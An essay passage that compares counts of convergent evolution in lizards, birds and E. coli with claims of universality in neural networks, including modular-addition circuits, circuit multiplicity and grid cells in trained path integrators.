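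The contrast may be more complicated than convergence versus its absence. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* attributes the difference to which forms live together, rather than to whether a lineage diversified into them. Zelditch and colleagues also cite a study that reports convergence among mainland anoles. In any case, the 88 per cent figure describes four neighbouring islands that closely related lizards colonised, so it can't be generalised to other places, even for anoles.

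### Nearly every living bird

The closest thing to a census is a database of almost 10,000 bird species, more than 99 per cent of those known. A team led by Imperial College London and University College London assembled it from 60,000 museum specimens, according to Dunning's *Global database of all bird species shows how body shape predicts lifestyle*. The team recorded body mass and eight dimensions of the beak, wings, tail and legs. These measurements predicted, with 70 to 85 per cent accuracy, what a bird eats and how it finds food. Alex Pigot, the study's first author, concluded that evolution "is a predictable process" and that replaying it would probably produce organisms much like today's.

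Pigot also worked on *Dietary niche and the evolution of cranial morphology in birds* (Felice, Tobias and colleagues, 2019), which had a very different result. The team placed 757 points on three-dimensional scans of the skulls of 352 species, from 159 of the 195 living families, and sorted the birds into nine diet groups. Diet explained only 7 per cent of the variation in skull shape after they allowed for ancestry. Skull shape was also only weakly related to the birds' scores on 30 kinds of foraging behaviour, such as catching insects in flight or probing for them in crevices.

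One reason for the difference is that the larger study measured wings, legs and tails, which may matter more than the skull. Birds of prey often kill with their talons. Another is that the two studies make predictions in opposite directions. Suppose seed-eating birds have three kinds of beak, all equally common, and no other birds have any of them. Someone who sees one of these beaks can name the diet every time, but someone told only that a bird eats seeds can name its beak only a third of the time. A claim of structural necessity requires predicting the structure from the task, but the accuracy of 70 to 85 per cent is for the reverse.

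Relatedness could also inflate that accuracy, since one duck's measurements help to predict what another duck eats. The database team checked this and found that birds with the same diet are more alike than expected from their ancestry. So there is real convergence across the whole class, but there are still far fewer than 10,000 independent trials.

The choice of species can change the result even for a single body part. *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform* found that ancestry had little influence on wing outline, whereas an earlier study had found a strong one. The later paper suggests that the disagreement may come from the datasets, which differ about tenfold in size and include different birds.

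A census of living species also misses extinct cases of convergence. Dunning's example is the auks, a northern family that includes puffins and guillemots and resembles the penguins of the south. Unlike penguins, all living auks can fly. Two lineages of auks lost the ability to fly, but both are extinct. Watanabe, Field and Matsuoka (2020), in *Wing Musculature Reconstruction in Extinct Flightless Auks*, reconstructed the muscles and ligaments of their wings and concluded that these auks had converged with penguins only incompletely, because the ancestors of the two groups differed. The database therefore omits the auks that lived most like penguins. Including them would have made the resemblance look closer in way of life but less perfect in anatomy.

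Extinction may not remove lineages evenly. *Diving into a dead-end* reports that diving evolved several times in waterbirds, with a lack of reversals, and that it affected how fast lineages multiplied or died out. The number of diving waterbirds alive today thus depends on both how often diving evolved and what happened to those lineages afterwards.

Rails, a family of ground-living and marsh birds, allow a better-controlled comparison because over 30 of their more than 130 species are flightless and the rest can fly. *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* (Gaspar, Gibb and Trewick, 2020) compared the two groups and found that distantly related flightless rails had evolved smaller wings and breastbones, wider hips and sturdier thigh bones. The flying rails are the kind of comparison group that Geddes found missing from studies of fast-growing countries. Still, all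 rails inherited much the same body, and losing part of an unused wing is presumably easier than evolving something new.

### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In the laboratory, researchers can control both the ancestor and the conditions. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 experiments on 17 species, including Lenski's 12 populations of *E. coli*, whose history is the best known. Lenski's team started all 12 from a single clone in 1988 and has kept them in flasks with a limited supply of glucose. Every day the team moves a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample.

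By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, the populations had evolved similarly in some ways and diverged in others, as the table below shows. The last column gives the range of underlying rates compatible with each count, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Outcome | Populations | Compatible rates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100 per cent |
| Much higher mutation rate | 6 of 12 | 21 to 79 per cent |
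| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 of 12 | 0.2 to 38 per cent |

The number of populations is known exactly, but it is small. Even if all 12 share an outcome, the result is compatible with an underlying rate of one exception in every four populations. The three outcomes in the first row also differ in how informative they are. Fitness here means how well a population competes with its ancestor in the flask, so higher fitness shows that all 12 improved at this task but not how they did so. Larger cells are closer to the kind of shared structure that claims of necessity are about.

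The populations look less alike in their DNA. Many of the same genes changed in several or all of the populations, but the exact mutation was rarely the same. We would expect this if a gene can be improved in many ways. If 100 different mutations in a gene were equally likely and equally useful, two populations that each acquired one would share the same mutation only 1 per cent of the time. Someone could therefore describe the same experiment as highly repeatable when comparing genes and barely repeatable when comparing mutations.

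Most of the populations have similar fitness on glucose, but their fitness varies considerably on other food. Many have also split into two or more coexisting types, and nobody yet knows whether this usually happens for the same reasons. So a researcher who measured only growth on glucose would have missed much of the divergence.

The measured rate at which populations evolve the ability to use citrate depends on when we measure it. Only one population evolved the ability, after about 31,000 generations, so the rate measured at 30,000 would have been zero. Adding up the generations that each population spent without the ability, in the spirit of Foote's proposal, gives one origin in roughly 750,000 generations. That average is also misleading, because the chance of evolving the ability was not constant.

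### Restarting from frozen samples

To investigate the citrate result, Blount and his colleagues replayed the population's evolution, which Gould had thought impossible. They revived bacteria from 16 points in its history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. The ability to grow on citrate reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Some earlier change must have made this ability more likely to evolve, long before that change was of any use for growing on citrate.

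Later work explained part of the history. The mutation that allows growth on citrate would have been slightly helpful to the original ancestor, but bacteria with better mutations for using glucose would have outcompeted any that had it. Those glucose mutations then made the citrate mutation harmful. Further mutations made it slightly helpful again, and some of these seem to have helped the bacteria use acetate, a waste product. By then, strongly beneficial new mutations were no longer sweeping through the population, so the weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

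This makes it harder to say what the other 11 populations failed to do. They had citrate in their flasks the whole time, and it would have been a valuable food, but for much of the experiment the first step towards using it may have been worthless or harmful to them. The rate of 1 in 12 is specific to this ancestor in this medium. Another team obtained more citrate-using mutants by selecting for them intensely over a long period, which shows the trait is less rare when the conditions favour it more strongly.

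Replays can also show that an apparent accident was fairly predictable. In another of the 12 populations, one lineage eventually replaced another that had been fitter early on. When researchers restarted the competition from early samples, the eventual winners were more likely to acquire mutations with large benefits. An interaction between mutations in two places in the genome accounted for the difference.

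Another experiment grew *E. coli* with phage lambda, a virus that enters the bacterium by attaching to a protein on its surface. The virus evolved the ability to enter through a different protein, and replays showed that this depended on mutations in the bacteria, which were evolving at the same time. A virus population that never gains this ability has therefore not necessarily failed at the same task. Even when every flask starts out the same, the bacteria may evolve differently and change the conditions the virus faces.

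### Populations with different histories

Of the 51 studies in the review, 35 let identical populations evolve in identical conditions to measure how far chance alone makes evolution diverge. In 14 studies, researchers put populations with different histories in the same environment. These studies are more relevant to convergence in nature, where lineages never start out identical. Five studies used replays, and some used more than one design. Starting with identical populations is roughly like retraining a neural network with a new seed, while starting with populations that have different histories is roughly like training networks with different architectures on the same data.

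In the first experiment designed to measure the effect of history, researchers took one clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on maltose instead of glucose. At first the 36 populations varied greatly in fitness, but after 1,000 generations they had become much more alike. Similar experiments have often found that fitness converges while genetic differences remain.

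Evolutionary history had more lasting effects in other organisms. Two closely related strains of a virus had very different capacities to adapt further, and strains of *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their environments have differed. This fits what several surveys of gene reuse found among wild species.

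Populations that start from the same ancestor don't always evolve in the same way either. Five populations of algae that evolved with extra carbon dioxide responded in two very different ways. A study of only five populations can show that there is more than one outcome, but not how common each one is.

Researchers have also begun to run replicated experiments outdoors. Guppies without predators evolved slower life histories, and lizards forced to use narrow perches evolved shorter legs. These early results suggest that evolution is highly repeatable, but there are few of them. The founding animals also carried plenty of genetic variation, so populations may have evolved alike because selection acted on the same existing variants.

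The laboratory results probably make evolution look more repeatable than it is in nature. A flask with one main food offers few niches, and Blount and colleagues suggest that environments with several resources or a spatial structure offer more. The experiments are also short by evolutionary standards and mostly use microbes, which don't develop complex bodies. On the other hand, an exception that had not appeared by 30,000 generations had appeared by 65,000, and longer experiments might repeat some outcomes that have so far occurred only once.

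Researchers know how many populations they have but lack a complete list of traits. Measuring traits is slow and costs more than sequencing a genome, so most studies examine only a few. If researchers choose traits they already expect to change, those traits will score higher than traits in general. Blount and colleagues also chose the 51 studies for their variety, so the share that found repeatable evolution would not be a fair estimate for all such experiments.

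### How the counts differ from the lists

Someone compiling a catalogue from these same studies could find something to include in every one.

| Study | A likely catalogue entry | The fuller result |
|---|---|---|
| Skulls of three groups | Long skulls in horses, kangaroos, deer and rabbits | Diet explains 3 to 4 per cent of shape |
| Squirrel jaws | Miniature bark-gougers | Convergence in 2 of 7 diets |
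| Large-island anoles | Six repeated body forms | 21 of 24 combinations, or 23 of 32 with two of the one-offs |
| Lenski's *E. coli* | Larger cells | 12 of 12, but 1 of 12 for use of citrate |

The four entries would look equally impressive in the catalogue. In the fuller results, convergence ranges from nearly certain to rare, depending on how closely related the organisms are, how demanding the task is and how finely we describe the outcome. A catalogue of exceptions would include the citrate users and the snail-crushing anoles, but none of the 12 populations with larger cells.

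We can't average these results to get a general rate of convergence, because nobody chose the groups at random. Researchers have a good reason to measure a whole group after somebody has noticed striking resemblances in it, and the anoles were already famous for repeatedly evolving the same forms. Zelditch and colleagues found much less convergence in squirrels than other researchers had reported in damselfish, or between boas and pythons, but they warn that the studies used different kinds of data and methods, so the gap may not be a real difference between the animals.

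If they do, the bias returns at the level of groups. Suppose there are 100 groups, and species converge 80 per cent of the time in 20 of them and 10 per cent of the time in the other 80. The average rate is 24 per cent. If biologists study half of the first kind and one in 20 of the second, the average rate in their 14 groups will be 60 per cent, even if they measure every species in all 14.

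## Reports of the same circuits and algorithms in different networks

Many reports of universality come from close study of one or a few networks. They resemble entries in a catalogue of convergent evolution, because a researcher finds a structure in one network, recognises it in another and records the match. However, one of the earliest studies of the question also reported the total number of structures compared, including those that did not match.

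### Convergent learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image-recognition network modelled on AlexNet four times with different seeds. The four resulting networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent, and the team asked whether they had also learned the same features.

Researchers ran the same images through different networks and recorded how strongly each unit responded. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated with it best. They included every unit, whether or not anyone could say what it detected.

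| Layer | Units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 37 per cent |
| 3 | 63 per cent |
| 4 | 92 per cent |
| 5 | 75 per cent |

Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They printed the eight best and eight worst matches for each layer, and the best were nearly perfect even in the third layer. A reader who saw only the best matches would have greatly overestimated how similar the networks were.

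A unit in one network may have no match in another even if both networks represent the same feature. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, which leaves one unit without a partner. When Li and colleagues used several units in one network to predict a single unit in another, they could predict each first-layer unit well with about five units on average, and two or three were enough in the second layer. The method worked badly in the deeper layers, and they couldn't tell whether the features there differed or their fitting procedure had failed.

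### The circuits programme

Five years later, Olah and colleagues started from individual units they could explain, mainly in InceptionV1. They made three claims that they called speculative, the last of which was universality. They compared these with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues' evidence for universality consisted of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, both of which appeared in the same four networks. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and smooth texture on the other, which probably helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They also described a unit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads at any angle and another that detects cars, but reported no counterparts in other networks.

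Olah and colleagues had much stronger evidence for what a feature does than for its recurrence across networks. They gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves, including tests on artificial curves and hand-set weights that largely reproduced the units' behaviour. They wanted similar rigour for universality, which would mean showing that the same features form in many models, then that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation alone would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could respond to many of the same images. This is a fair objection to the method of Li and colleagues. But Olah and colleagues had not yet done the more rigorous comparison, so they called their evidence for universality anecdotal.

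They also wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these don't change every year.

### How a feature gets into a report

Researchers have to recognise a feature before they can report that it recurs in different networks. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying neurons, and they think that most neurons, or combinations of neurons, are understandable. But researchers can't easily report that a neuron recurs if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and cars.

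Researchers can report a feature as shared only if they look for it in a second network. Once they have a name and a picture for curve detectors in InceptionV1, they know what to look for in VGG19. Nobody has a similar reason to search VGG19 for a feature that InceptionV1 lacks. Biologists who test *Mc1r* first in every dark animal likewise favour a candidate they already know.

Suppose a layer has 500 units and researchers can explain 100 of them. If 80 of those 100 have counterparts in another network, but 40 of the other 400 do, then 120 of the 500 units, or 24 per cent, have counterparts. A team that checks every unit it can explain will report 80 per cent, and a team that publishes only its matches will report 100 per cent.

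It seems likely that recognisable features recur more often than others, but we don't know that they do. Neuroscientists believe that brains also contain curve detectors, so a feature may be easy for people to recognise for the same reason that networks keep learning it. People can also come to recognise features they didn't expect to find. High-low frequency detectors, for example, puzzled Olah and colleagues until they found a simple description of them.

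### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is a much simpler task than recognising images, so researchers can work out a network's whole method. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the result by a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, and 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers often use a prime modulus such as 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add. They train the network on most of these pairs and test it on the rest.

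Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call that method the Clock and report finding a second method, the Pizza, in very similar networks.

Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. With a modulus of 12, 0 is at 0° and each number is 30° further round than the last. So 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

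The Clock adds the two angles. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it uses the trigonometric rules for the cosine and sine of a sum:

first coordinate = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

second coordinate = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. This method requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other. A transformer can do that with attention, which uses the inputs themselves to set how much each one contributes.

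The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers, which is (0.25, 0.07). The table shows the midpoints for this pair and four others.

| Sum | Answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | none | 0 |

The first three pairs all have the answer 1, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. The line runs in two directions, 15° and 195°, and doubling either gives 30°, the position of 1. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza.

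The network can approximately double the angle without multiplying the inputs. It takes the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18. It does the same after turning the axes by 45°, which gives 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09. The point (0.18, 0.09) is at about 27°, and the nearest number is 1. Ordinary units can easily take absolute values, so the Pizza algorithm doesn't need attention.

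The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 33 per cent, compared with 91 per cent with three circles.

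This weakness also helps tell the methods apart. In a Pizza network, the score for the correct answer should fall as the two inputs get further apart on a circle, but in a Clock network the distance shouldn't affect it. Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle in one network and compared its outputs with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

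### Small changes that switch the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues built transformers in which they could turn attention down gradually, from its normal strength to a fixed equal weighting of both inputs. Among the networks with clean circles, most learned the Pizza when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, this boundary occurred at stronger attention. Some networks near the boundary seemed to combine the two methods. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the settings or the starting weights can change which algorithm a network learns.

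All the networks in this comparison got every test question right, so their accuracy doesn't show which method they use. A researcher who studied only full-attention networks of the usual width could have found the Clock repeatedly and concluded that the task requires it. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a full-attention network eight times as wide as usual, so even full attention doesn't guarantee the Clock.

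However, their comparison of Clock and Pizza leaves out most of the networks that solved the task. Only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The share was 10 per cent with two layers, 12 per cent with three and 6 per cent with four. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. They set a strict standard for a clean circle, so some of the excluded networks may have used a less tidy version of the same methods. (They also removed the networks that failed the task, but a claim of structural necessity doesn't cover those.)

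Researchers who cite the work can easily leave out these exclusions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a two-dimensional circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, and cites seven papers, including one by Zhong and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues did find circles, but the citation doesn't mention that about two-thirds of their successful one-layer networks failed the test for them.

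### The same method with different parts

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the idea on a wider family of tasks. In mathematics, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get a third. The numbers on a clock form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where the rule is to do one shuffle after another.

"A Toy Model of Universality" proposed a method that a network could use to combine two elements of any finite group. The network turns each element into a matrix, a grid of numbers that can represent an action such as a rotation. It then multiplies the two matrices and picks the answer that best fits the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the Clock algorithm. Most groups can be written as matrices in several basic ways, called irreducible representations, and networks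 can use different selections of these to solve the task. Researchers can therefore test separately whether networks share the method (weak universality) and whether they also use the same representations (strong universality).

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and reported that all of them used the method. If we treat the 56 networks as one random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 6 per cent of such networks are exceptions. The result supports weak universality.

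They then trained 50 replicates on shuffles of five objects. Networks most often learned two representations, typically the same two, but some learned different ones or more than two. None of the 50 learned the representation with the largest matrices, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent. The networks also often learned one representation over another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that strong universality fails here, and that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

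This is closer to a census than to a list, because Chughtai and colleagues chose the groups and the number of seeds and then counted every network. But its value depends on whether they identified the networks' method correctly. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and reported a different method, which sorts the shuffles into blocks called cosets. If Stander and colleagues are right, the earlier study counted all its shuffle networks but misidentified the method they use.

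### The reply that one algorithm covers them all

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent variety in how networks perform modular addition comes from describing the networks in too much detail. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that we can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The theorem lets us replace one large problem with two smaller ones.

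We can't split a prime such as 59 in this way, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a run of neighbouring numbers on one circle, which narrows down the answer. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another, so combining a few circles identifies the correct answer. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same method.

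The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, several designs, many seeds and both prime and composite moduli. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons in many of these networks with the simple waves that the theory predicts, and those networks stayed accurate. The theory also predicts that a small number of circles, growing with the logarithm of the modulus, should be enough, and the networks fitted this pattern closely. The description is therefore specific enough to exclude some networks, presumably including any that had merely memorised the sums.

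Largely the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to hidden neurons in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the disc of midpoints that was supposed to distinguish a Pizza. They argue that a true Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Zhong and colleagues had classified networks by their outputs and by how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, so the disagreement is partly about which part of the network to examine.

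The 2025 papers concede several differences between networks:

- McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry out the plan. They compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can write in more than one way.
- The plan works with randomly chosen circles, so it doesn't predict that two networks will use the same ones.
- Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. *On the geometry and topology of representations* counts this as the same family of shapes, because a disc is a flattened torus.
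- Some one-layer networks use every available circle, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own coding of the numbers reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they ask whether networks learn something that everyone has missed.

They also did not test groups between the extremes of clock arithmetic and shuffles. Their method fits waves to neurons without requiring clean circles, so it might explain many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. But they trained their own new networks instead of re-examining those.

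The reply therefore makes a good case for weak universality in modular addition but does not change Chughtai and colleagues' conclusion about strong universality. As with the aye-aye and the woodpecker, whether two solutions count as the same depends on how closely we describe them. A broad description is enough to tell us what kind of computation to expect in a new model, but not to find and edit the same circuit there.

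### Many explanations of one network

So far we have assumed that a network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

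Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by removing parts of the network and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 that did. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logical steps and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for units that carry them out. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network, with perfect matches for both.

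Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, so the totals exaggerate the variety. But as the width of the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the team searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and choosing the smallest didn't reliably narrow the candidates to one.

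Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Models that do many tasks may therefore have fewer explanations, since they may have less spare capacity. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They also point out that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one to be useful. It may be enough that it predicts what the network will do and how to change it.

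### Why this is a second source of selection

Two kinds of selection can bias claims that two networks contain the same circuit. Selective recording affects which networks and features enter the literature. When a network has many valid explanations, researchers also choose which one to publish, and that choice would distort the results even if they studied every network in existence.

Suppose that there are 100 possible explanations of how a network does a task, and that 20 of them, drawn independently for each network, are valid. One team publishes a valid explanation of the first network. If a second team tests that explanation on the second network, it will be valid 20 per cent of the time. If the second team instead picks one of the second network's 20 valid explanations at random, its choice will match the published one only 1 per cent of the time. Under a looser standard that makes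 80 explanations valid for each network, the first figure rises to 80 per cent even though the networks are no more alike, while the second stays at 1 per cent.

Researchers usually have good reason to try the known explanation first, so this selection will often make networks look more alike than they are. It can also make them look more different, because two teams with different theories could examine the same network and report different algorithms. This may have happened with the networks that learned shuffles. Training more replicates would not correct either error.

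Language models are too large for anyone to list every explanation of a behaviour, but several studies from 2026 suggest that they have the same problem, with different circuits explaining the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this in the Pythia family of language models, at up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so the problem may be milder for tasks that a model does well. But the result depended on how the researchers disabled a neuron. Setting its activity to zero and replacing it with activity from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

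It is less clear how much the alternatives differ in what they do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares them to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function, but the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable.

The circuit researchers find also depends on the examples they use to define the task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in examples with the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may handle different examples of one task in different ways, and that the usual methods can merge these into a single circuit. A published circuit could then be a mixture that the model never uses as a whole.

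How much a match means also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same blocks of the model. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Two networks that match only in their large components may still do the task in different ways.

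## Large sweeps of trained recurrent networks

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train thousands of them, examine every one and count how many contain a given structure. They know the denominator exactly, but they also choose it by deciding which kinds of network to train and how many of each. One such count started a long argument about grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are.

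### Grid cells and path integration

An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. Grid cells, in a brain region called the medial entorhinal cortex, seem to be important for it. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews evidence that disrupting these cells makes animals worse at path integration. Each grid cell fires at many places, spaced across the floor in a regular hexagonal pattern. A rodent's grid cells form only a handful of groups, called modules, and all the cells in a module share one spacing and orientation. Grid cells send signals to place cells in the hippocampus, which typically fire at only one or a few places.

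To model this system, researchers use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one moment to the next:

new state = *F*(old state, new input)

Training adjusts the weights in *F*. For path integration, the input is the simulated animal's velocity and the output is its position, which the network must compute by adding up the movements. After training, researchers map where in the arena each unit is active.

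From 2018, several teams reported that networks trained on path integration developed units resembling grid cells. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) write in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that hexagonal grids arise in such networks "under simple biologically plausible constraints". If path integration alone were responsible, this would be an excellent case for structural necessity, because the pattern is highly specific and a rat and a computer program share no developmental machinery.

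### The sweep of 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around an arena 2.2 metres square. They used a plain recurrent network and three designs with gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps. They also varied how the units respond to their input, the training procedure, the starting weights, the penalties on large weights and the random seed.

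The most important setting turned out to be the output code, the form in which a network has to report its position.

| Output code | What the network reports | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | Two coordinates | No |
| Polar | A distance and an angle | No |
| Gaussian | Activity of simulated place cells, each with one smooth bump | Almost never |
| Difference of Gaussians | The same, with a ring of inhibition around each bump | Rarely |
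| Difference of softmaxes | A similar bump and ring from a different formula | More often, but not reliably |

A network passed the test of path integration if its average error was under 10 centimetres, and most networks passed. The test for grid cells used a grid score, which measures how closely a unit's map has sixfold symmetry. Schaeffer and colleagues leniently counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold, 0.8 in their main comparison. Few networks passed this test, and their count is an upper limit because some units with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern also score above the threshold.

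The settings chosen for the sweep also favoured grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test every combination, so they concentrated on settings close to those in earlier papers, especially ones that had already produced grids. The share of networks with grid-like units is therefore probably higher in the sweep than it would be across a wider range of settings.

*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) proposed that, with the difference-of-Gaussians code, grids should form within a narrow range of ratios between the strength of the bump and that of the ring. Schaeffer and colleagues searched this range particularly closely, training 1,086 networks within it. Only one had grid scores as good as those of networks trained on the difference of softmaxes. Two other runs with the same settings as that network but different seeds scored poorly.

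If we treat the 1,086 runs as a random sample, the underlying success rate is between 0.002 and 0.5 per cent. Someone who published only the successful run could describe it accurately and share code that reproduced it every time with the same seed, and readers still could not tell that it was exceptional.

Other details also suggested that the grid cells came from the output code rather than the task. Three earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal strengths, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version in the papers, no grids formed. When grids did form, their spacing depended on the bump width the programmer had chosen, and almost every network had a single module. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and often several fields per cell. Networks that had to reproduce this variety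 tracked position just as accurately but had no grid cells.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these models if biologists hadn't already discovered them. This is a form of ascertainment bias in the choice of model settings. If researchers adjust a model until it resembles the brain and then report the final version, the resemblance is weak evidence of what the task requires.

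### The defence

Sorscher and his co-authors could reply that their theory already explained most of the failures. It starts from the fact that a network's units have to reproduce the output code with as little activity as possible. The best way to do so depends on how the similarity of the code at two locations changes with the distance between them.

We can describe this similarity as a sum of waves across the floor of the arena, and an efficient network will mostly use the strongest waves. With plain Gaussian bumps, the longest waves are the strongest. A ring of inhibition weakens the long waves, so the strongest waves have one intermediate length and run in every direction. Many mixtures of these waves would work about equally well, but if the units' activity can't be negative, the best mixture is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal grid.

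Sorscher and colleagues got the same results in all three designs they tested. Broad bumps without a ring gave square grids, a ring gave irregular patterns, and a ring with non-negative activity gave hexagonal grids.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) argue in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, the Cartesian, polar and Gaussian runs don't belong in the denominator when calculating how often grids emerge, because the theory never predicted hexagonal grids for them. Similarly, a count of places where no koala-like animal evolved should exclude places without eucalyptus.

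This kind of exclusion can be legitimate. The theory dates from 2019, three years before the sweep, and anyone can apply its conditions to a run without knowing whether grids formed. If Sorscher and colleagues had set the conditions after seeing which runs failed, the restricted rate would mean very little.

### The rejoinder

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, object that the theory describes the waves in the output code and would apply even if the network did no path integration. Networks that receive no velocity signal, and so can't integrate their path, also develop grids when trained on the same output code. One of the three designs that Sorscher and colleagues tested was such a network.

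Geddes found this kind of comparison missing from studies of economic growth, and here it points to the output code rather than the task. The difference of softmaxes also didn't make the networks any better at tracking position.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that grids did not form reliably even in the region where the theory predicts them. Non-negative networks formed square grids as well as hexagonal ones, even with 20 times as much training as in the original work. Sorscher and colleagues had released new code that produced square grids from Gaussian bumps, but it used a more complicated design. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the learning rate or reduced the dropout (the random silencing of units during training), the grids vanished, although the networks still tracked position well.

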